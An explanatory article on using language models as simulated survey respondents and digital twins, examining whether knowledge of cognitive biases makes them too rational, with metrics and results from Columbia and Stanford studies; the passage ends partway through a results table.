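# Does Knowing About Biases Make a Simulated Human Less Faithful?

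## What it means to simulate an ordinary decision maker

A simulated human is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a person would. Researchers give it the survey items, puzzles and economic games they would otherwise give to volunteers, and treat the replies as data about people. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says the output should be accurate and verifiable enough to use as if it came from human subjects. Fidelity, the standard for these simulations, is how closely the simulated answers match those of the real people they stand for, including their mistakes and how much they differ from one another.

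The main attraction is cost. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* estimates that only 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. (Verasight sells access to panels of human respondents, so it has a stake in the question.) A model answers immediately and cheaply. Anthis and colleagues add that simulation lets researchers study things they could hardly test on people, such as a large policy change. Some users build a silicon sample, a set of model answers that replaces a survey sample, and others build digital twins, each imitating one real individual. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) lists start-ups, polling companies, consulting firms and Fortune 500 companies among those working with such synthetic data.

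### How a language model arrives at an answer

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every short piece of text, roughly a word or part of a word, that could come next. A program draws one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. A model can therefore usually give different answers to the same question, and a researcher can see their spread by asking it many times or, with some models, by reading the probabilities directly. This suits simulation well because answers also vary across a population.

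The probabilities come from training. A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing, which includes people making mistakes and textbooks explaining those mistakes. Post-training then makes the base model more useful. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow a user's requests, from reasoning training, which teaches it to write out steps and reach the correct answer. A model that has had a lot of reasoning training, usually with rewards for correct answers, is called a reasoning model, and it works through a problem at length before it answers.

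Binz and colleagues note that most simulation studies use post-trained models, because these are easy to get and prompt. The usual simulated human is therefore an assistant instructed to play somebody else. These instructions, called the persona prompt, describe the person the model must answer as, such as a 52-year-old bus driver who left school at sixteen, and the question follows. The persona prompt changes how likely the model is to give each answer, but it does not remove anything that training put into the model.

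### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people say 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05. Five cents is the normative answer, the one that logic, probability or expected value prescribes. (Expected value is the average payoff of a gamble, with each outcome weighted by its probability.)

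The 10-cent answer comes from a heuristic, a mental shortcut that usually works but sometimes misleads. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A New Twist on a Classic Puzzle*, people replace "costs $1 more than the ball" with the simpler "costs $1" and subtract that from the total. If the bat did cost $1, this would give the correct price for the ball.

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from the normative answer, meaning that people tend to make the same mistake. Stieger and Reips (2016), in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, gave the bat-and-ball question to 2,272 German-speaking volunteers of all ages. Of these, 68.1 percent answered 10 cents, 28.3 percent gave the correct answer of 5 cents, and 2.3 percent gave some other number; the rest left it blank. If people were merely bad at arithmetic, their wrong answers would have varied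 more, but about thirty times as many people answered 10 cents as gave any other wrong answer.

The error is also hard to correct. *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, by the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd, discusses 59 studies of the question by Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick. When the experimenters told online participants that 10 cents was wrong, nearly half still gave that answer.

Leaving out blank responses, a model simulating Stieger and Reips's volunteers should answer 10 cents about 69 times in 100, 5 cents about 29 times, and something else about twice. A model that always answers 5 cents solves the problem correctly but mispredicts about 71 of every 100 people. Always answering 10 cents reduces that to 31, and passes if the only check is whether the model reproduces the most common answer. It is still a poor simulation because no one in the simulated population gets the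 question right, so it can't be used to study who does. Among volunteers who had never met such puzzles, those with a university degree solved an average of 1.55 of the test's three questions, compared with 0.93 for those with only primary schooling.

Making every simulated person wrong 69 percent of the time on every question would not help either. The same volunteers answered two other trick questions, one about machines making widgets and one about lily pads doubling in area each day, and only about a third of them fell for each. The error rate depends on the question as well as the people. This is why Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, warn that a simulated population can fail by eliminating human-like error.

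### Three meanings of "knowing about a bias"

Saying that a language model "knows about" the bat-and-ball error can mean at least three things, which may have different effects.

One kind of knowledge is descriptive, meaning that the training text contained accounts of the bias. A model trained on web text has very probably encountered a famous puzzle, its solution, and an explanation of why people get it wrong. Stieger and Reips found 8,570 web pages with the question's opening words a decade ago. About 45 percent of their volunteers had seen these or similar problems before. Those volunteers solved an average of 1.65 of the three problems, against 1.21 for the newcomers, so exposure helped but they still made many errors.

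In trained correctness, training has made the model good at reaching the normative answer. This takes no knowledge of psychology, since a model that solves simple equations will also solve the bat-and-ball puzzle. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, tested for this ability with 150 newly written variants of the three classic puzzles. They replaced the bat and ball with a rice cooker and a food processor, for example, so that a memorised "5 cents" would not help. A late version of OpenAI's GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to 86.7 percent of the variants. When the experimenters removed the "more than" wording from the bat-and-ball variants, it answered all of them correctly, which suggests that it had been taking much the same shortcut as people do. GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 98.6 percent of the original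 variants correctly. Hagendorff and Fabi thought the most likely cause was training on step-by-step reasoning, but OpenAI had not published enough detail for them to check.

Correct answers can also come from pre-training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed two sizes of an open model, OLMo3, through saved copies from its pre-training. They used 200 reworded versions of each puzzle and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the right answer and the tempting one. The larger model switched back and forth between favouring each answer, while the smaller one largely favoured the equivalent of 10 cents. So a base model may already favour 5 cents, and which answer it favours can depend on its size and on when its developers stopped training. The smaller model also shows that a model can have descriptive knowledge without trained correctness,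 since it trained on trillions of words of text and still largely favoured the tempting answer.

The remaining meaning is a warning in the prompt, where the experimenter names the bias or writes that people often get the question wrong. The warning lasts for one conversation, and the researcher can add or remove it. Its proper effect depends on whom it is meant for. If the simulated person hears it, a faithful simulation should often still make the mistake, as Meyer and Frederick's participants did. If it is a note to the model about how the person behaves, it should move the model's error rate towards the human rate. A prompt that reads "people tend to say 10 cents here" could be meant either way, and a model could respond by avoiding the error or by imitating it.

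The distinction is useful in practice because different experiments isolate different kinds of knowledge. Adding or deleting a sentence changes only the warning. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version changes the training but keeps the text the model learned from mostly the same. Descriptive knowledge is the hardest to isolate because doing so requires controlling what the model was trained on.

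### Three predictions

What should such knowledge do to fidelity? There are three plausible answers, and each predicts a different pattern of replies to the bat-and-ball question.

Knowing about biases may help a model simulate people, because it needs information about an error to imitate it at the right rate, and the research literature is full of such information. On this view, a model trained on more of this literature comes closer to the 69–29–2 split. The best support comes from a forecasting test by Hewitt and colleagues, described by Anthis and colleagues, that used 70 experiments with representative American samples. GPT-4 predicted 91 percent of the variation in average treatment effects (how much each experimental change moved people's answers on average), after an adjustment for measurement error. However, a model can forecast average shifts well and still give poor answers when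 it has to simulate participants one at a time.

Knowledge may instead lead the model to *correct* the error. The model then answers as it was trained to rather than as the person would, and nearly every simulated person says 5 cents. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models may pick up human heuristics from human text, and that reasoning training then overwrites them because it optimises for normatively correct responses. Weatherhead and colleagues found a very clear case. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 471 persona prompts in each of four runs, with a stated level of reflectiveness that ranged from low to high. The personas then took two four-question tests of the bat-and-ball kind. Every persona in every run got full marks on both, including those described as unreflective, while under 10 percent of the human sample got full marks.

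Or the model may caricature the error. A textbook writer will say that people answer 10 cents, and has less reason to discuss the three in ten or so who don't. A model that follows the textbook will have its simulated ordinary people answer 10 cents nearly every time. Models can caricature groups too. Anthis and colleagues point out that a prompt which states someone's ethnicity may steer a model towards text *about* that group as well as text *by* its members, and text about a group tends to emphasise what sets it apart. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that synthetic survey respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

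These predictions compete for any given model and question, but more than one of them can hold across the field. The literature review in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) cites evidence that models behave like the rational "economic man" of traditional theory and also evidence that they amplify stereotypes more than people do. Correction and caricature can also occur in the same simulated sample and cancel out. In Weatherhead and colleagues' run with the newer Claude Sonnet 5, half the personas had full marks on one of the tests, and most of the others got nearly everything wrong. Only 20 percent scored two or three out of four, compared with 73 percent of people. Yet the personas gave the tempting wrong answer 33.3 percent of the time, the same as the human rate after an adjustment for people who had seen the questions before, so the average alone would seem to support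 the first prediction.

### What depends on the answer

A simulation can mislead a researcher by understating or exaggerating a bias. Anthis and colleagues think simulations are already good enough for cautious use in pilot studies. In a pilot study of a new bias, a model that corrects errors will show no effect, and the researcher may drop a study that would have worked. If the model caricatures human errors instead, it will show a huge effect, and the researcher, expecting a similar effect in people, may recruit far too few participants to detect the real one.

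Pollsters mostly ask questions that have no normative answer, so caricature is probably the greater danger for them. The evidence so far is not encouraging. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic surveys built from digital twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially bad errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 US Senate races in November 2026, synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight), against 6.4 for same-day polling averages. Political campaigns are still interested. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes focus groups made up entirely of simulated people.

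Designers of AI systems have a further reason to care, because a system that helps people has to anticipate their mistakes. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, prompted by the finding in the title. Binz and colleagues envision simulated patients for training psychiatrists, simulated publics for testing policies before they take effect, and simulated learners for planning lessons. If a simulated learner always gives the correct answer to the bat-and-ball problem, 5 cents, the tutoring program never prepares an explanation for children who say 10. A learner that always says 10 leads the program to give every child that explanation, including those who answered correctly.

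## Scoring simulated respondents against real ones

A simulation that answers 5 cents every time, or 10 cents every time, is clearly unrealistic. Most simulations have less obvious errors, so researchers need a score to measure how large they are. Several scores are in common use, and they can rank the same two simulations in opposite orders.

Researchers began by comparing whole samples of simulated and real respondents. Argyle and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3, now a very old model, short first-person backstories that matched real participants in American surveys, and compared its answers with the participants' answers. They concluded that a model prompted this way could reproduce the opinions of many different subgroups. In most later studies, researchers also describe real people to a model, collect simulated answers and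 compare them with the real ones.

Bisbee (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, had ChatGPT take on a series of personas and rate how warmly it felt towards 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey. But comparing only the averages would not have revealed that the ratings varied less across personas than they do across real people.

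### Matching one person at a time

Digital twins let a researcher compare each person's answers with the simulation's. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, define individual accuracy as 1 − (mean absolute deviation / range). The absolute deviation is the distance between the person's answer and the twin's, and the range is the highest possible answer minus the lowest. A scale from 1 to 7 has a range of 6, so if the person answers 5 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. When answers have no natural order, as with religion, researchers usually count exact matches instead.

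This score is easy to understand, but a person can score high without knowing anything about the respondents. If answers are spread evenly along a scale, someone who always picks the midpoint will be off by only a quarter of the range on average and so score 0.75. An accuracy of 0.75 therefore means little until we know what an uninformed guess would score on the same questions.

Correlation across people measures whether, on a given question, the people who gave higher answers have twins who also gave higher answers. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Peng and colleagues illustrate how it differs from accuracy with two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographics might both answer 3, while twins given more information might answer 3 and 5. Each set of answers is off by one point on average, but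 only the second puts the two people in the right order. Their data showed a similar pattern. On a question about lack of control, extra information raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Correlation doesn't detect a constant difference between simulated and real scores. If every simulated person solved exactly two more puzzles than the real one, the correlation would be perfect even though the simulation was far too rational. Researchers also compute correlation in two ways that are easy to confuse. Peng and colleagues take one question and correlate across people. The alternative is to take one person and correlate across questions. This usually gives a much higher number, because nearly everyone agrees with some statements more than others, and a model can learn that pattern without any information about the individual.

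### Matching the spread of answers

A silicon sample often has no real counterpart for each simulated person, so researchers can compare the two sets of answers only as wholes. The simplest comparison is the difference of means. Peng and colleagues divide this difference by the standard deviation of the human answers (a measure of how widely they spread) so that they can compare questions with different scales. The means can match even when the spreads differ, as Bisbee's result shows. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, as they did among Claude Sonnet 5's personas.

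Dividing the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real answers compares their spread. A ratio below 1 means the simulated people are too alike. But a simulation can have the right spread around the wrong average, or reach the right spread by clustering answers at the two ends of the scale.

Negative log-likelihood uses the probabilities a model assigns, not just the answer it gives. For each real person, the researcher takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that person's actual answer, then averages over people. A lower average is better.

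Suppose 60 percent of people choose a guaranteed payment over a gamble. One model gives the guaranteed payment a probability of 95 percent for everybody, so its loss is −(0.6 × ln 0.95 + 0.4 × ln 0.05), or about 1.23. Another model gives it 60 percent, so its loss is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or about 0.67. Both models give the guaranteed payment the higher probability, so a check on the most common answer would not distinguish them. If each model draws its answers at random from its probabilities, the other scores are as follows.

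| Score | Model gives the safe option 95% | Model gives the safe option 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy (share of people matched) | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Correlation across people | 0 | 0 |
| Difference of means, in human standard deviations | 0.71 | 0 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 0.44 | 1 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 1.23 | 0.67 |

Individual accuracy gives a higher score to the worse simulation. If a model can't tell people apart, it matches the most people by predicting the majority choice every time, and a model that reproduces the minority matches fewer. So a researcher who adjusts a prompt until individual accuracy peaks may be selecting for caricature. Log-likelihood tends to penalize caricature instead. Most of the 1.23 loss comes from the 40 percent of people whose choice the model treated as nearly impossible, and a model that gave each option 50 percent would do much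 better, at 0.69.

The 0.67 is the lowest loss any model can get here without distinguishing between people. A model that predicted which people were cautious could get a lower loss. Log-likelihood therefore depends both on predicting individuals and on matching the spread of responses, but it does not show which of these a model fails to do, or in which direction it errs.

Log loss also takes more work to compute, especially when the researcher has to estimate the probabilities by counting repeated answers. If a model answers 5 cents in all of 100 attempts, the estimated probability of 10 cents is zero, and the loss becomes infinite as soon as one real person answers 10 cents. Researchers usually fix this by adding a small number to every count. The result then depends partly on that number, so a study should report it.

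### People do not fully agree with themselves

Even a perfect simulation would not score 100 percent, because people change their answers. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, since revised with much newer models), Park, Zou and colleagues asked 1,052 American adults the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On 150 items from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes and circumstances, people repeated their earlier answer 79.5 percent of the time. It would be unreasonable to expect a simulation to predict their answers more accurately than that.

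Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by this test-retest figure, treating it as a ceiling, and report the result as relative accuracy. Peng and colleagues mention two earlier studies of digital twins that reported 85 and 88 percent on this basis. Relative accuracy can be high even for a method that ignores differences between people. On Park and colleagues' items, giving everybody the sample's most common answer is right 59.3 percent of the time, which is 75 percent of the ceiling. A more informative measure is how much of the distance between this floor and the ceiling a simulation covers. Park and colleagues' simulation from demographic descriptions was right 60.4 percent of the time, which gives it a relative accuracy of 76 percent but covers only about 5 percent of that distance.

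A model's agreement with itself can't replace the human retest, because a model that always answers 5 cents is perfectly consistent whether or not people answer that way. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a study by Jahn and colleagues in which ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini produced 21 synthetic datasets about plant-based meat, and the researchers surveyed real people for comparison. Over three weekly waves, the synthetic samples could become good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming equally good at reproducing the human ones.

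### The Columbia digital-twin mega-study

Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, applied several of these scores to a large set of new studies. They began with Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which over 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions. To create each simulated respondent, or twin, the team gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 one person's complete answers, about 128,000 characters of text. These covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and included the person's earlier responses to 16 experiments on heuristics and biases.

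Between April and June 2025 the team invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. Their twins answered the same questions. The studies covered subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods and the sharing of misinformation, and measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to apply for a particular job. The team preregistered the studies, outcomes and basic scores, putting them on record in advance. Many of the questions were new, whereas earlier tests of twins had relied on well-known surveys and experiments, which could have appeared in the models' training data.

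To see what the personal data contributed, the team ran the same model with less of it.

| Information in the prompt | Individual accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Nearly all the improvement in accuracy over random answers came from the model's general idea of what people say. Knowing a person's answers to more than 500 questions added 0.014, and the difference from knowing just the 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. Correlation improved more, but only to 0.197, which is weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. Part of the model's correlation doesn't reflect knowledge of individuals. Some participants saw different versions of a question,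 and a model with no personal data reached 0.080 by responding to the wording.

The twins' averages were not very accurate either. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that an estimate from the twins is about as precise as one from a random sample of ten people.

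The team also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several versions of Gemini up to Gemini 3 Pro, and a GPT-4.1 with further training on the Twin-2K-500 data, but none clearly beat the original. The best version overall was GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down to zero, at a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 0.752. GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, and the others are not the strongest of late 2026 either, but the models tested differ enough to suggest that a newer model alone would not fix the problem.

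Another comparison suggests that the questions were hard to predict from the available data by any method. The team trained a conventional statistical model, built from decision trees, on other participants' answers to each target question, and gave it the same 500 answers about each person that the twins had. Even after training on 650 participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen nobody's answers to the target question, matched the correlation of a model trained on about 180 people. A researcher who wants to know who will react more strongly to something could therefore use the twins instead of surveying that many people. On accuracy, the twins matched a model trained on only about 75 people.

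Experience with human subjects did little to help people predict the twins' behavior. The team asked 68 experts, mainly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments. Their predictions were consistent with the human effect in all five cases and with the twins' effect in only two.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors. This analysis was exploratory, as they had not preregistered hypotheses about how twins would go wrong. They describe five distortions.

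They call one *insufficient individuation*, meaning the twins are too alike. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were also closer to the same model without any personal data, at an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1, than to their own humans, at 0.252.

*Stereotyping* concerns where they moved. The distance between a full twin and one given only demographics was 0.132, smaller still. The model seems to have relied heavily on age, sex, party and other demographics, even when it had hundreds of more specific answers to draw on. It did not ignore those answers entirely, since the full twins had the better correlation.

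*Representation bias* means that some people get better twins than others. Accuracy tended to be higher for participants with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. An average over the whole sample hides these differences, so researchers also need to compute scores for each group.

Peng and colleagues use the term *ideological biases* for a lean in the content of the answers. Compared with their humans' answers, the twins' answers showed more agreement that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They were also more favorable to technology, with greater acceptance of hiring algorithms and lower ratings of how intrusive targeted advertising is. In the twins' creativity ratings, an idea scored lower for having come from a human.

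The remaining distortion, hyper-rationality, is the one that bears most directly on knowledge of biases.

### How the twins were too rational

A simulation is hyper-rational when its simulated people give normative answers more often than real people do. Peng and colleagues found signs of this in several of the 19 studies. Where questions had objectively correct answers, as in a study about fees and surcharges, the twins, unlike the humans, tended to know all the answers. In another study, the twins picked answers that reflected stronger quantitative intuition. They were also more likely than people to consider what the platform would recommend next when choosing what to watch or read online.

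The clearest tests used choices between products, and the twins reproduced neither the attraction effect nor the compromise effect. The attraction effect can appear when a shop sells a cheap product and a better, more expensive one. If the shop adds a third that is plainly worse than the expensive one but not worse than the cheap one, more people tend to buy the expensive one. In the compromise effect, an option gains buyers when a more extreme alternative makes it the middle choice. Neither should happen to someone with settled preferences, since the extra product doesn't change the original two.

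But the twins did not resist every bias. People tend to stay with whatever option is already in place, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins failed to show it in a newly designed study but showed it strongly in a version taken from a well-known 2003 experiment. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably learned the 2003 result from its training text. If so, the twins were correcting the bias in an unfamiliar study and reproducing it in a familiar one. A researcher who pooled the two studies might have found a default effect of about the right size.

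This evidence is more suggestive than precise. In their main text, Peng and colleagues give the direction of each result but not its size. They also group together results that may have different causes. A twin that knows the surcharge rules has facts that its human lacks, while a twin that ignores a decoy product is choosing more consistently than its human. Telling the first twin to reason less carefully would not obviously make it forget the rules.

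In the broader results, correlations between twins and humans were higher than average on cognitive outcomes. The twins were apparently better at ranking people on these questions than on political ones, even though they performed too well overall. Anyone who scores a simulation by correlation alone could therefore mistake cognitive tasks for its strongest area. Peng and colleagues instead recommend using new problems with correct answers and directly comparing how often twins and people get them wrong.

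### The Stanford simulations

Park and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford University, measured many of the same distortions and reached a more favourable conclusion. An AI interviewer talked with each of the 1,052 participants for about two hours, starting with their life story and asking follow-up questions. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, took part in five published experiments, and played five economic games for real money. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 different parts of this material and asked it to imitate each person. They withheld the answers they wanted to predict and removed survey items that overlapped too closely with what the model could see.

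On the General Social Survey, using a demographic description was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Interviews raised accuracy to 69.4 percent, survey answers to 69.3, and the two combined to 72.8. That is about two thirds of the way from the accuracy of guessing the most common answer to the consistency with which people repeated their own answers. When the researchers removed a random 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

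They also tracked eight distortions, most of which Peng and colleagues or other researchers had reported before. These measures were not part of the preregistered plan.

| Distortion | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Distance between answer distributions, in steps on the answer scale | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
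| Average correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of all variation along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Hyper-rationality in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The correlations between questions, the share of variation along one dimension and the link with ideology all measure how a person's answers fit together. Scoring one question at a time cannot reveal errors in that fit. The simulated people were more coherent than real people, who often hold an odd mixture of views, and you could guess much of what a simulated person thought from their politics.

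The inflated experimental effects matter for the pilot studies discussed earlier. Researchers usually express an effect as the difference between two conditions divided by the spread of answers within them, so simulated people who are too alike will produce too large an effect even when the difference is right. Even with interviews and surveys combined, the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times as large as the human ones, though the two correlated at 0.92 across the five experiments. A simulation can apparently be good at telling large effects from small ones but useless for deciding how many participants to recruit, although five experiments is a small sample.

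Richer information reduced seven of the eight distortions by roughly half but did not reduce the eighth, hyper-rationality. In the simplest of the five games, the dictator game, a player divides money with a stranger and would earn most by keeping it all, but many people share. In the other games, too, a player can gain at the expense of a partner or a group. Park and colleagues measured how much closer the simulated choices were to the choice that earns most than to what participants did. The score was 0.042 with demographics and 0.043 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.013 for the participants.

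The errors for individuals show the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations from demographics missed people's choices in the games by 0.27 on average, and those from interviews and surveys by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28. When the participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. So a two-hour conversation about someone's life, which helped a great deal in predicting their opinions, did not help the model predict how they would treat a stranger when money was involved.

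The team also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the interviews, surveys and target answers of other participants. This model did better than Claude on the survey, at 75.2 percent, and reduced most of the distortions further. In the games, it gave the same answer for nearly everyone, and its hyper-rationality score stayed about where it was. The researchers add that the model now contributed too much instead of too little. A hyper-rationality score can therefore stay about the same when the error reverses direction, so it helps to look at the choices in each game as well.

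### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree mainly about whether personal data helps. Peng and colleagues found that simulations given over 500 of a person's answers were barely more accurate than those given 14 demographic facts. Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys improved accuracy by more than 12 percentage points. The studies also differ on whether a detailed simulation resembles the individual or a generic person. The Columbia twins were closer to the generic model. Stanford's simulations from demographics also agreed more often with a generic simulation (75 percent of the time) than with the real person (61 percent), but those from interviews and surveys agreed more often with the real person (73 percent) than with the generic simulation (64 percent).

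Some of this difference comes from how the studies score answers. Peng and colleagues' accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses, so random answers reach 0.629. Park and colleagues counted exact matches on the General Social Survey, where random guessing gets 35 percent, so improvements show up more clearly. Their personality results measure distance instead, which helps show how much the scoring explains. On a scale from 1 to 5, demographic simulations missed people's trait scores by 0.65 on average, and the combined ones by 0.47. On Peng and colleagues' measure, accuracy would rise from about 0.84 to 0.88. That gain looks much smaller than 12 points, but it is still about twenty times the 0.002 that Peng and colleagues found.

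Correlations have also misled readers who compare the two projects. An early version of the Stanford study reported far higher correlations than the Columbia study. Peng and colleagues point out that the Stanford team had calculated them across questions for each participant, while the Columbia team calculated them across participants for each question.

The type of question probably explains more than the scores do. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion, family and work, and so did the interviewer. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly answered about one in ten of the scored items and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. The Columbia studies asked people to react to articles, products and situations that had little to do with the 500 answers on file. Conventional statistical models support this explanation because they show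 the same pattern without using a language model. One that learned from other survey answers reached 72.6 percent on the Stanford survey items, almost exactly what Claude achieved. Such a model did poorly on the Columbia questions too.

The Stanford economic games resemble the Columbia questions in this respect, because the interviews and surveys contained little direct evidence of how people would play. Converting the errors in the games to Peng and colleagues' accuracy measure gives 0.73 for the demographic simulations, 0.71 for the combined ones and 0.61 for random choices. These are close to the Columbia figures, and again the extra information did not improve accuracy.

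Differences between models may explain some of the rest. Park and colleagues found that the richer material did less to correct the averages and distributions of GPT-4o, an older model, than those of Claude Opus 5.5. Peng and colleagues saw no such benefit from newer models, but they did not test one as recent as Opus 5.5. They have published their data and code, so someone could run a current model on the same 164 outcomes.

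The two studies agree on hyper-rationality, though they measure slightly different things. The Columbia tests include facts, quantitative judgment and consistent choice. The Stanford measure is about earning as much money as possible, and a person who shares in the dictator game has made no mistake if they care about the other player. A model could be too selfish in such games and still give the intuitive wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem. In both studies, telling the model more about the person did not remove the distortion, and Peng and colleagues even included the person's own answers to experiments on biases. This suggests that the cause is in the model, as Peng and colleagues suspect, and that a longer persona prompt is unlikely to remove the distortion.

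### Opinions and demographic groups

Much of the other recent evidence comes from opinion surveys, including the unfavourable test of synthetic respondents, mentioned earlier, that the Pew Research Center published in September 2026. (Pew interviews only real people for its own polls.)

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), published in December, compared three leading models' answers with those of real groups in ten American and Canadian surveys, on topics from health and crime to technology and values. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's overall average. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. This fits the Columbia finding on education and income. But in the Stanford study, using interviews and surveys together shrank the accuracy gaps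 by education and income until they were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people themselves answered, so better information may help.

Researchers disagree on whether models make groups too different or too similar. Smith reports that Pew's synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between groups. *Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of synthetic survey respondents, found that groups came out more alike than they are. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, above all between religious and ethnic groups. Ratto's results may reconcile these findings, since the models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and different models distorted the same group in different ways. If so, a correction that pushes all groups further apart, or closer together, would make some answers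 worse.

None of these surveys can show that a model is too rational, because an opinion about crime or taxes has no normative answer. A model that scores well on them can still be too rational. Claude Opus 5.5, given interviews and surveys, came within seven points of people's own consistency on the General Social Survey, but its simulated people played the economic games more like players trying to earn the most money than like their human counterparts.

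## Checking whether the model makes people too rational

A researcher who suspects that a model is too rational needs questions that have a normative answer and that people often get wrong in a predictable way. The researcher then compares the model's answers with both the normative answers and people's answers. Both comparisons are necessary because a model that gets few questions right may still make mistakes that people don't make.

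### How to run the check

The check starts with choosing questions on which the normative answer and the most common human answer differ, and writing down both before collecting any data. Arithmetic settles the normative answer to the bat-and-ball problem, but for gambles the normative answer depends on the theory. Expected value theory requires taking whichever option pays more on average. Expected utility theory, the usual standard in economics, lets an extra dollar matter less to someone who already has more, so a cautious person may prefer a sure $450 to an even chance of $1,000. It still requires that person to choose consistently when the same outcomes are described in different words.

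The next step is to collect human answers to the same wording, preferably from the population that the simulation stands for. Knowing that "most people" make an error isn't enough, since that could mean 55 percent or 90 percent.

Researchers can check whether a model makes people too rational by asking it each question many times and sorting the answers into normative answers, the usual human error, and everything else. Counting only right and wrong answers would combine the last two groups. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) found that most of the wrong answers from the models they tested did not come from a human bias. Even GPT-3.5, which showed human-like biases most often, did so in only 21.7 percent of cases.

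Small changes to a prompt can also shift the result. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgments. A researcher should therefore vary the labels and the order of the options. Collecting answers both with and without step-by-step reasoning is also worthwhile, because the reasoning makes a large difference.

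The experiment with 150 rewritten puzzles, such as those about rice cookers, is an example of this check. Its published version, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023), added answers from 455 people and compared them with answers from ten OpenAI models.

| Who answered | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer | Other answer |
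|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (late version) | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% | 4% |

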